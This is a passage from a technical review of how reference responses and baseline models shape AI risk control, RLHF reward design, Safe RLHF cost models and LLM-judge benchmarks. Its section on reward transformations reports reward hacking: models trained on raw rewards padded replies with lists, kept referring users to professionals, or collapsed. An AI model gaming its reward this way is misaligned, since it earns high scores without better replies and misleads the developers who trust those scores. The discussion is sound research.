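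The primary model alone averaged 0.676 points of excess severity and picked the reply that annotators found more helpful in 51.9% of cases. With $\alpha = 0.30$, the excess fell to 0.245 and agreement with annotators fell to 32.5%, still 3.7 percentage points higher than with random switching between the primary model and the guardian. The average excess stayed below the limit at all six levels tested. Results varied enough between runs that some individual runs probably exceeded it, which the guarantee permits.

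### Staying close to a policy known to be safe

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, begin with an existing *policy*, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. They assume that its average risk is already at or below a total limit $\alpha$. A new policy performs better but may be unsafe. They cap the probability of each response at $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

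$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\, \pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\big).$$

A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the safe policy gives the careful drain answer 90% of the time and the detailed one 10%, while the new policy gives them 20% and 80%. The average risk is 0.065 for the safe policy and 0.17 for the new one. With $\beta = 1$, the capped values are 0.2 for the careful answer and 0.1 for the detailed one, so the combined policy gives the careful answer two thirds of the time and the detailed one a third. Its average risk is 0.10, so $\beta = 1$ is the right choice if the limit is 0.10.

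A developer who doesn't know the risks has to estimate them. Prinster and colleagues do this without first trying the new policy on users, by using records of what the safe policy did and what went wrong. They give more weight to responses that the combined policy would produce more often, then raise $\beta$ step by step until a cautious estimate of the risk reaches the limit.

The guarantee allows a small excess. If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss is at most

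$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ would change, in relative terms, if one past case were replaced by another. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. For the version that people can actually run, the support comes from experiments.

In one of these experiments, a small language model designed sequences in a simplified version of protein engineering. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Moderate limits kept that share under control, and the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. The medical question-answering experiment tests a related technique, which deletes doubtful claims from answers instead of combining a new policy with a safe one. None of the experiments applies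 policy control to a chatbot's choice between helpful and harmful replies.

This hypothetical example compares the methods when the safe fallback has a failure rate of 4% instead of the 1% the developer expected. It uses plain probabilities for Safety Game.

| Method | What the developer sets | Total risk allowed if the alternative fails 1% of the time | If it fails 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
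| Safety Game | 3 points above the fallback | 4% | 7% |
| Conformal Arbitrage | 3 points above the guardian | 4% | 7% |
| Joshi and colleagues' switching rule | 5% in total | 5% | 5% |
| Conformal Policy Control | 5% in total | 5% | 5% |

A fixed total is easier to defend to a regulator or a customer, since it doesn't loosen when the fallback gets worse. But the last three methods enforce their limits only on average over prompts. A system with a 5% limit could be harmless on nineteen prompts in twenty and certain to do harm on the twentieth. Safety Game sets a limit for every prompt, which would protect users better if the scores were reliable. A developer could combine the two approaches by choosing one total risk for each kind of prompt and subtracting the fallback's measured risk from it to get $T$. The fallback's score would then cancel out of the limit, and the fallback's wording would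 matter only when the system showed it to someone.

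## Reference responses in training rewards

Besides choosing among finished replies, developers can use a reference response during training to decide how much reward each reply earns. Subtracting the reference's score from the reply's score leaves the model's goal unchanged and can at most make learning steadier. If developers then put the difference through a curve, the reference sets the level at which a reply counts as good enough.

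### Subtraction that only reduces noise

In *policy-gradient* training, a model writes a reply, receives a reward and becomes more or less likely to write that reply again. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. One reply with reward $r$ then moves the parameters by an amount proportional to

$$r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

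where the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the reply more likely. Trainers often subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward. Averaged over the replies the model might give, the baseline contributes

$$b(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. This works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the reply being scored, such as the reward of a refusal or the average reward of other replies to the same prompt.

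The baseline does affect how much the updates vary. Suppose a model with one parameter gives the earlier model's drain answer, worth 4, half the time and the careful answer, worth 6, the other half. The gradient is 0.5 for the careful answer and −0.5 for the earlier model's answer. Without a baseline, the parameter moves by $6 \times 0.5 = 3$ or $4 \times (-0.5) = -2$, which averages 0.5. With a baseline of 5, it moves by 0.5 whichever answer the model gives, so the average is the same but the updates no longer vary.

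Training on human preferences usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is a weight $\gamma$ times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The model that best balances reward against this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}.$$

Subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt divides all these terms by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same once they are rescaled to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues found that when they subtracted a reference's reward and changed nothing else, the trained model performed no differently.

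Dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes what training maximises. GRPO, a popular training method, scores a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analysed this for answers that are simply right or wrong. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer, plain policy-gradient training maximises the average of $p$ over the prompts, but with large groups GRPO in effect maximises the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. A small improvement on a question the model gets right 1% of the time then counts about five times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right half the time.

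The division can harm calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO to predict the probabilities of chance events became extremely overconfident, while models trained with GRPO without the division were well calibrated, even though the method still subtracted the group's average.

### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, nevertheless reported large gains from subtracting references. Before training, they sampled up to five answers to each prompt from the starting model. During training, they subtracted the average reward of those answers from the reward of each new reply:

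$$r_{\text{contrastive}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x, y_j^{\text{ref}}).$$

GPT-4 compared the contrastive models with ones trained in the usual way, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. On 100 helpfulness prompts, the contrastive models' margin of wins over losses grew from 2.9 percentage points with one reference to 14.7 with three and 18.5 with five. On 100 harmlessness prompts, the margins were 15.7, 11.7 and 17.7 points, with no clear trend. On 500 prompts of both kinds, a separate reward model preferred the contrastive models in 49.2%, 52.4% and 54.4% of cases. More references may help, but most of these differences are small given the number of prompts.

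Subtraction may not have caused the gains, because Shen and colleagues also rescaled the contrastive reward. Subtraction alone had slowed learning, so they multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the raw reward's running average to its own. This changes the goal by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model relative to the reward. It also makes the result depend again on the raw reward's arbitrary zero, which subtraction had removed. For example, if the raw reward averages 4 and the contrastive reward averages 1 (invented numbers), the multiplier is 4. Adding 10 to every raw reward leaves the contrastive rewards unchanged but raises the multiplier to 14.

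The paper's findings on hard prompts are also puzzling. Its theory implies that contrastive rewards give less weight to prompts where good answers are rare, yet in the experiments the largest improvements came on prompts where the starting model's answers had scored badly.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues gave the reference a larger role. They began by asking what training should achieve, and answered that the model should write replies as the starting model would if it could keep only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each reply should then be proportional to its old probability times the chance that it is good. Adding a setting $\gamma$ for how strongly to favour good replies gives the target

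$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Training with a reward $u$ and a KL penalty of weight $\gamma$ leads to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$, rescaled. The two match if

$$u(x,y) = \log P(\text{good} \mid x,y).$$

It remains to define "good". A reward model trained on comparisons can't supply the definition, because its zero is arbitrary for each prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore count a reply as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of that as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, so the reward for training is

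$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(r_{\text{ref}} - r)$. Far below the reference, the slope is close to 1, so an extra point of raw reward is worth almost a full point. It is worth half a point at the reference and about 0.02 points when the raw reward is 4 points above it. A model therefore gains much more from improving its bad replies than its good ones.

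Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two replies that beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. With raw rewards and $\gamma = 1$, training multiplies the probability of the better reply relative to the other by the ratio of their odds of beating the reference, $999/99$, or about 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies by the ratio of their probabilities of beating the reference, $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would hardly notice the difference between the two replies, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably either.

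The transformation also changes how two goals combine. Suppose one reply has a 90% chance of beating its reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness. Another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Adding raw rewards multiplies the odds, which gives $9 \times 9 = 81$ for the balanced reply and $(0.45/0.55) \times 99 = 81$ for the lopsided one, so training favours neither. Adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities, and the balanced reply gains by a factor of

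$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.99} \approx 1.8.$$

The product is the chance that a reply is good on both counts, if the two judgments are independent given the prompt and reply. OpenAI's safe-completion reward also multiplies helpfulness by safety, but does not measure either against a reference response.

### Two references for two goals

Wang and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference when they trained for harmlessness alone. They considered a reply good enough if it did no more harm than a refusal. This bar is too low when the person asking is already in danger, which is also a problem with using a refusal as a fallback.

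For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their rewards. They estimated this percentile by training two small models to predict the mean and spread of the rewards for a prompt, and assuming the rewards followed a bell curve. The helpfulness reference is a number for each prompt rather than the reward of a specific response. They recommend choosing a level that represents a good response, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions.

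A refusal would not work as the helpfulness reference because nearly every real answer beats it. The table below shows how much training raises the probability of a better reply relative to a worse one, with the drain example's helpfulness scores as rewards and $\gamma$ set to 1.

| Reward used in training | Careful answer (6) relative to earlier answer (4) | Detailed answer (8) relative to careful answer (6) |
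|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 7.4 times | 7.4 times |
| Transformed, flat refusal as reference (1) | 1.04 times | 1.01 times |
| Transformed, reference at 5 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Transformed, reference at 10 | 7.3 times | 6.6 times |

The refusal is too low a reference. Even the mediocre earlier answer then has a 95% chance of counting as good, so the model gains almost nothing by improving on it, and improvement stops early. With a reference of 5, the model gains a lot by reaching the careful answer and less by going further. A reference of 10 is too high because it is above all three answers, so the curve has little effect and the result is close to using raw rewards.

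When Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, they balanced the two goals with references instead of weights. Lowering the reference for one goal makes that goal easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other. They no longer used a refusal as the harmlessness reference. For choosing the best of several samples, they set both references at the starting model's median. For training, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile, because the best weighted sum of raw rewards also gave more weight to helpfulness. They say these choices are probably not optimal.

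A fixed reference of zero for every prompt did worse than raw rewards in their helpfulness experiment, yet some developers transform raw scores with curves centered on zero. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes training in which the reward for harmless prompts is the sigmoid of a reward model's raw score. The reward therefore rises fastest at a raw score of zero, whatever quality that score represents for that model. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies a curve with a threshold to harmlessness and leaves helpfulness unchanged. The researchers chose a threshold of 0 after trying several settings. The resulting model beat one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. So a fixed threshold can work if developers tune it, but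 they would have to tune it again for another reward model.

### Measuring improvement against another mark

Wang and colleagues tested their models against different references from those used in training. They trained a larger reward model on the same preferences to judge the replies. A reply won on helpfulness if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers, and on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. They chose these levels to make winning hard enough to show a gap between the methods.

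By this definition, a model no better than the starting model would win about 15% of the time on helpfulness and 5% on harmlessness. It would win half the time against a random answer from the starting model. A reported win rate of 50% could therefore mean a large improvement or none, depending on the baseline. For harmlessness, training compared replies with a refusal, while the test compared them with the starting model's safest 5%, so a reply could be good enough in training and still lose in the test.

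A strong reference can reveal differences that a weak one hides, since two models that nearly always beat the weak one look the same. But choosing a reference because it separates the methods could exaggerate the difference between them. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by checking other percentiles, where they report consistent results, and by having a PaLM 2 model compare the trained models' replies with random ones from the starting model.

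The transformed reward did better on both measures, for both goals, at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without giving better replies. Models trained on raw helpfulness rewards wrote more and more lists, while those trained on raw harmlessness rewards kept telling people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both patterns were much weaker with the transformed reward. Replies from models trained on it also had more tightly grouped rewards, with fewer very low and very high ones.

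The appendix reports tests at other evaluation percentiles but doesn't vary the reference used in training. The experiments therefore support having a sensible reference for each prompt, but provide little evidence on whether the 85th percentile is better than the 70th or the 95th.

### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues use the chance of beating the reference itself as the reward, instead of its logarithm. They call the method Preference As Reward. With $M$ reference responses from the starting model, the reward is

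$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_m^{\text{ref}})\big).$$

This reward stays between 0 and 1. At the start of training, the model's replies score about the same as the references. The sigmoid is steepest at that point, so the model learns quickly at first, then more slowly as its replies score further above the references.

Raising a reply's chance of beating the reference from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the sigmoid reward, the same as raising it from 50% to 51%. With the logarithmic reward, the first improvement adds 0.69 and the second adds 0.02. The logarithmic reward therefore gives a stronger incentive to improve the worst replies, but the sigmoid reward stays within fixed limits.

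Fu and colleagues compared the methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and having DeepSeek-V3 judge its answers against the starting model's. Adjusted for length, the win rates were 70.8% for the model trained with Preference As Reward, 47.6% for the one trained with the log-sigmoid, and 0.1% for the one trained on raw rewards, which had collapsed. In this experiment, the log-sigmoid did not prevent reward hacking, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had found.

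Differences in the strength of the KL penalty may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for each kind of reward and compared models that had moved equally far from the starting point. They needed weaker penalties for transformed rewards. Fu and colleagues used a single strength of 0.005 by default, and a given penalty restrains a model much more when rewards can't exceed 1 than when they can grow without limit. Fu and colleagues also found that strengthening the penalty reduced reward hacking with raw rewards.

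The reference only partly explains the method's success. A method that rescales rewards from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, has no reference response and still won 67.0%. S-shaped curves did worse without a reference, which is better evidence that it helps. One reference worked about as well as ten. The same paper reports that the predicted chance of beating the reference tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. This supports Wang and colleagues' doubt that a reward model can distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

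Fu and colleagues say that their method has a limited effect on the best performance a model reaches during training. Its main benefit is keeping performance high for longer, which makes it easier for developers to choose when to stop. The benefit depends on the model and the training method. With Qwen3-4B and GRPO, raw rewards did slightly better, winning 84% of comparisons versus 81% for their method.

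A reference model can also show how hard each prompt is. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, wanted models to solve more problems within several attempts, instead of becoming more reliable on problems they could already solve. They estimate how often the starting model solves each problem, work out the success rate $p^*$ that the best trained model would reach, and multiply the reward for a correct answer by

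$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1},$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts. With four attempts, a correct answer earns about 2 if $p^*$ is 0.2 and only 0.004 if $p^*$ is 0.9. For rewards that can take any value, they suggest using the share of the starting model's answers that a reply beats, and then applying a curve. That share depends only on the order of the rewards, so the reward model's arbitrary zero has no effect on it.

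### Safe RLHF and its unseen reference

All these references come from replies written by a person or a model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead measured harm relative to a hypothetical reply on the border between safe and unsafe. They trained a *cost model* that scores this reply as zero and gives higher scores to more harmful replies.

Annotators supplied two kinds of judgment. They labelled each reply harmful or harmless, and they said which of two replies was more harmful. Write $C(y)$ for the cost of a reply to a given prompt, and let $s$ be 1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. For a pair in which $y_w$ is more harmful than $y_l$, training minimises

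$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

The first term depends only on the difference between the costs, so it doesn't determine where zero falls. The other two terms push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with a virtual response $y_0$, which has a cost of exactly 0. Harmful replies should score as more harmful than $y_0$, and harmless replies as less harmful. The labels alone set the zero point, so $y_0$ needs no text, and its wording can't affect the scores as the wording of a refusal can.

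Zero matters here because the model is trained to maximise helpfulness while keeping its average cost, plus an adjustable margin, at or below 0. The penalty for cost automatically grows when the average is too high and shrinks when it is low enough, giving helpfulness more weight.

Like the average limits on risk in the previous section, this one lets very safe replies make up for harmful ones. Still, when Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open model, through three rounds of training, the share of its replies that people labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. None of the seven fixed penalty weights they tested balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as their method did.

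### Does ranking safe replies move the border?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the cost model puts the border between harmless and harmful replies in the wrong place. Annotators compare harmless replies with each other as well as with harmful ones. If a harmless reply is repeatedly judged less safe than other harmless replies, the comparisons raise its cost, perhaps above zero. Pandit and colleagues argue that the labels can't prevent this, because $K$ replies to a prompt have only $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. Dai and colleagues collected three to six replies to each prompt, which makes 3 to 15 comparisons.

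Their worked example has a very safe reply with a cost fixed at −0.9 and a slightly less safe one with cost $C_2$. The second reply settles where the upward push from $N$ comparisons equals the downward push from $K$ labels:

$$N\,\sigma(-0.9 - C_2) = K\,\sigma(C_2).$$

At $C_2 = 0.1$, this gives $N \approx 2K$. Five replies make ten comparisons, exactly twice the number of labels, so a reply annotators labelled safe would end up just inside the unsafe region.

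The example overstates the upward push. It counts all ten comparisons against the one reply, although each of five replies appears in only four. It also leaves out how Dai and colleagues' formula uses the labels. Each pair brings one comparison and both replies' labels, so a reply's label counts once for every comparison the reply is in. If the less safe reply loses every comparison to replies with a cost of −0.9, its cost settles where

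$$\sigma(-0.9 - C_2) = \sigma(C_2), \qquad \text{that is, at } C_2 = -0.45.$$

The comparisons move the reply's score halfway to zero. In this formula, comparisons with replies that score below zero can never push a reply labelled safe above zero. Its score could still become positive if annotators ranked the reply as more harmful than one they had labelled unsafe, or if the cost model generalised badly from other prompts.

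Cost models can generalise badly. Dai and colleagues' cost models put between 84.5% and 95.6% of test replies on the correct side of zero, where positive costs mark a reply as harmful. But Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF model gave a cost of 0.80 to a reply advising someone to call a locksmith, and 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They attribute such mistakes to alarming keywords, a different fault from the one in their worked example.

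Pandit and colleagues instead use a classifier that learns only from safe and unsafe labels and gives each reply a score from 0 to 1. It agreed with people about 92% of the time, and people preferred the resulting model to Safe RLHF's in about 60% of comparisons. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, so the classifier may not account for all of the improvement. Dai and colleagues had already tried using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, and it improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. A model that still gives many harmful replies probably needs both labels, which mark the border between safe and unsafe, and comparisons, which show which of two harmful replies is worse.

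Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, instead trained their cost model on comparisons alone, but still used zero as the standard limit. Their method returns a trained model only if a statistical test on separate prompts shows, with a chosen level of confidence, that its average cost is within the limit. Without labels, however, adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well and could make a passing model fail. The test can therefore be statistically sound without showing whether people would call the replies safe.

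They also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, with one run at each. Models trained with their method passed at all five, while those trained with Safe RLHF's average limit passed at 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12. This shows which method reaches lower costs, but none of the five limits corresponds to a known level of harm. Their direct comparisons are easier to interpret because they don't depend on where the cost scale's zero is. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's replies more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, with the rest tied.

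## Other models as the baseline

Direct comparisons don't need a zero point, but comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, since 22 models make 231 pairs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore compare every model with one anchor model. On each prompt, a judge reads the answers from the anchor and the tested model and picks the better one. The tested model's *win rate* is the share of prompts on which it wins, counting a tie as half a win.

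### Why a win rate is not a distance

A win rate measures how often a model beats the baseline model, but not by how much. A model whose answers are slightly better on every prompt wins 100% of the time. A model whose answers are far better on half the prompts and slightly worse on the rest wins 50%, the same as a copy of the baseline.

Win rates also bunch up near 0% and 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of strength $s$ beats an anchor of strength $a$ with probability $\sigma(s-a)$. The strengths in this table are invented.

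| Model's strength | Win rate against an anchor of strength 0 | Win rate against an anchor of strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |

Each model is one unit stronger than the one above it. Against the weak anchor, the gaps between them are 15 and 7 percentage points, and against the stronger anchor they are both 23. If $w$ is the win rate, the formula

$$s - a = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

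recovers the equal steps, but it magnifies small errors near the ends. Going from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70 units, and going from 50% to 51% counts as 0.04.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe each model. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge scores two models on two prompts (the scores are again invented). One anchor would score 4 on both prompts and the other would score 6.

| Model | Scores on the two prompts | Win rate against the anchor scoring 4 | Win rate against the anchor scoring 6 |
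|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 and 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Uneven | 9 and 3 | 50% | 50% |

Steady leads with the weaker anchor and Uneven leads with the stronger one, because a model can beat a weak anchor by being reliably adequate but needs excellent responses, at least some of the time, to beat a strong one. The choice of anchor can therefore affect which of these qualities is rewarded, even when the judge makes no mistakes.

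### Which anchors rank models well

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of anchor matters on Arena-Hard v2.0, which has 500 difficult user queries, such as programming and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing prompts. They had five judges compare the answers from every pair of 22 models on every prompt, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in all. They then made each model the anchor in turn and ranked the models using only the comparisons with that anchor. They checked each ranking against the same judge's ranking from all pairs and against people's ranking on Arena.

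They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings get 1, and unrelated ones get about 0. These are some results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Anchor | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
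| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor for reproducing the all-pairs ranking. The ranking it produced had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the all-pairs ranking, which means the two disagreed on 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst anchor was o3, with a correlation of 0.818, or 21 pairs. Against the human ranking, the best anchor was Qwen3 32B, which put about 21% of pairs in the wrong order, and o3 was again the worst, with 34%.

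o3 was also the strongest model in the test. When the researchers plotted each anchor's agreement with the all-pairs ranking against its own rank, the points formed an upside-down U, with the best anchors in the middle. This is awkward for benchmark designers, who often pick a very strong model as a gold standard or a very weak one as a simple baseline. The evidence against strong anchors is the more consistent, since o3 was the worst anchor by both measures with all five judges. Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model according to DeepSeek-V3, was a better anchor than average with two of the other judges, though those judges may have ranked it higher.

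Agreement with the all-pairs ranking shows only how well an anchor reproduces the judge's own judgments. DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking agreed with people at 0.495, and six of the 22 single anchors agreed with people more closely. The anchor seems to matter about as much as the judge. Switching judges changed the all-pairs ranking's agreement with people by up to 0.18, while switching anchors changed agreement by up to 0.16 with one judge and 0.30 with another.

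### Informative comparisons

An anchor helps to rank two models only on prompts where they get different verdicts against it. o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparing the other models with o3 on those prompts does little to rank them.

Suppose that $k$ of an anchor's $m$ rivals beat it on a prompt and the rest lose. The share of pairs of rivals that the prompt separates is

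$$\frac{k(m-k)}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

With 21 rivals, an anchor separates no pairs of rivals if they all beat it or all lose to it, about 10% of pairs if one beats it, and 52% if ten do. Arena-Hard's judges also distinguish clear wins from slight ones, which separates some more pairs. Counting these pairs too, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor, 51% with Llama 4 Maverick and 61% with o3 Mini. Anchors with more informative comparisons also tended to give rankings closer to the one from comparing every pair of models directly.

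Uninformative comparisons raise the number of prompts a benchmark needs. The next table shows how many prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the better of two models, using a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate.

| Share of informative prompts that the better model wins | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
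| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60–40 advantage with either anchor, but not a 55–45 advantage. A test that also uses the size of each win needs about 930 prompts to detect a 55–45 advantage with an anchor of average informativeness, still more than the benchmark has.

Adding prompts doesn't fix a bad anchor. As the number of prompts increased, the average anchor's agreement with people reached that of the all-pairs ranking at around 600 prompts, but agreement with o3 as the anchor stayed far lower. The Steady and Uneven example suggests a possible reason. If a very strong anchor favors models that are occasionally excellent, more prompts of the same kind will only measure that preference more precisely.

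Evaluators can find a good anchor with a small test. Estimates of informativeness from only ten prompts and as few as three models correlated above 0.86 with estimates from the full data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding the strongest and weakest models and publishing the anchor's informativeness with the results. For three models or fewer, they recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor. A middling model becomes a weak one as models improve, so a benchmark that uses one as its anchor has to replace it from time to time, and win rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

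### A flat refusal as the anchor

The study did not test a refusal as the anchor, but a refusal would probably be a worse anchor for helpfulness than any model in the study. The problem is the same as with training rewards, because nearly every real answer to a harmless prompt beats "I cannot help with that." If all 21 models compared with the refusal beat it, the prompt doesn't distinguish between them unless the judge rates some wins as clear and others as slight.

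The nearest evidence comes from a smaller test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, with 11 models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Rankings based on the best anchors, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, agreed with the all-pairs ranking at 0.964. With Falcon 40B, an early and weak open model, as the anchor, agreement was only 0.600, and even its responses are attempts to answer the question.

Suppose one model beats a baseline refusal on 99% of 750 prompts and another on 98%. The difference is seven or eight prompts, which could easily be chance. On harmful prompts, a refusal baseline would separate models that comply from those that decline, but would hardly distinguish among those that decline. The win rate on a mixed test would then depend largely on how many of its prompts were harmful.

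A refusal can still work well as the zero point of a numerical score, because subtracting its score from those of the other replies preserves the differences between them. If a judge only picks the winner between each reply and the refusal, the earlier model's drain answer and the careful answer each get one win, although their scores differ by 2 points.

### When judges go in circles

Ranking models through an anchor assumes that the judge's preferences are *transitive*. If the judge prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B, it should also prefer A to B. Some judges violate this assumption by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

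Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles among 20 models on AlpacaEval, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each answer of being better. They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

One study examined four groups of three models in detail. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 8.5% of prompts when the three models were similar in strength and on 4.0% when they differed widely. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts in every group.

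Most of those cases are not circles, because the count includes prompts on which A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A sensible judge could produce that pattern, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. When Xu and colleagues dropped the tie rule, leaving almost only true circles, the rates fell to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

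Without ties, the weaker judge no longer looks worse. The researchers suggest that it has fixed biases, such as favoring long answers, which make its verdicts consistent. So a judge can be consistent without being good. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that puts the candidates in a random order and then answers every comparison accordingly. Its preferences are never circular, but its ranking is completely different on the next run. In the paper's own tests, which asked models who should get housing or emergency care first, Llama had the fewest circular preferences and Qwen gave the most stable rankings across runs. The paper also reviews earlier studies and reports that circular preferences are common, vary between models and tasks, and get worse with weaker judges.

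Circles on single prompts mostly disappear in averages. Xu and colleagues found none among the 20 models' overall win rates, although one appeared when they used a single call per comparison with the answers in random order. The overall win rates still didn't fit a single scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are equally strong, GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. (GPT-4-Turbo was the judge as well as a contestant.)

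Mismatches of this size can reorder models that are close together. The researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them, and two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of models on average. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because swapping two neighbours changes the position of both. Rankings can also change without circular preferences, since the order of Steady and Uneven depends on the baseline even though their judge is perfectly consistent.

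As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other in a round-robin tournament, then fitting a Bradley–Terry strength to each. This raised the Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, which for 20 models means 13 pairs in the wrong order instead of 17. Both figures include a correction for judges' preference for long answers. The correction made a much bigger difference than the tournament, since without it the figures were 0.632 and 0.684.

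A tournament called SWIM was designed to need fewer matches than a round robin. It first pairs a new model with a random opponent, then repeatedly with whichever remaining model is closest to it in estimated strength. Adding a twentieth model takes 5 matches instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin.

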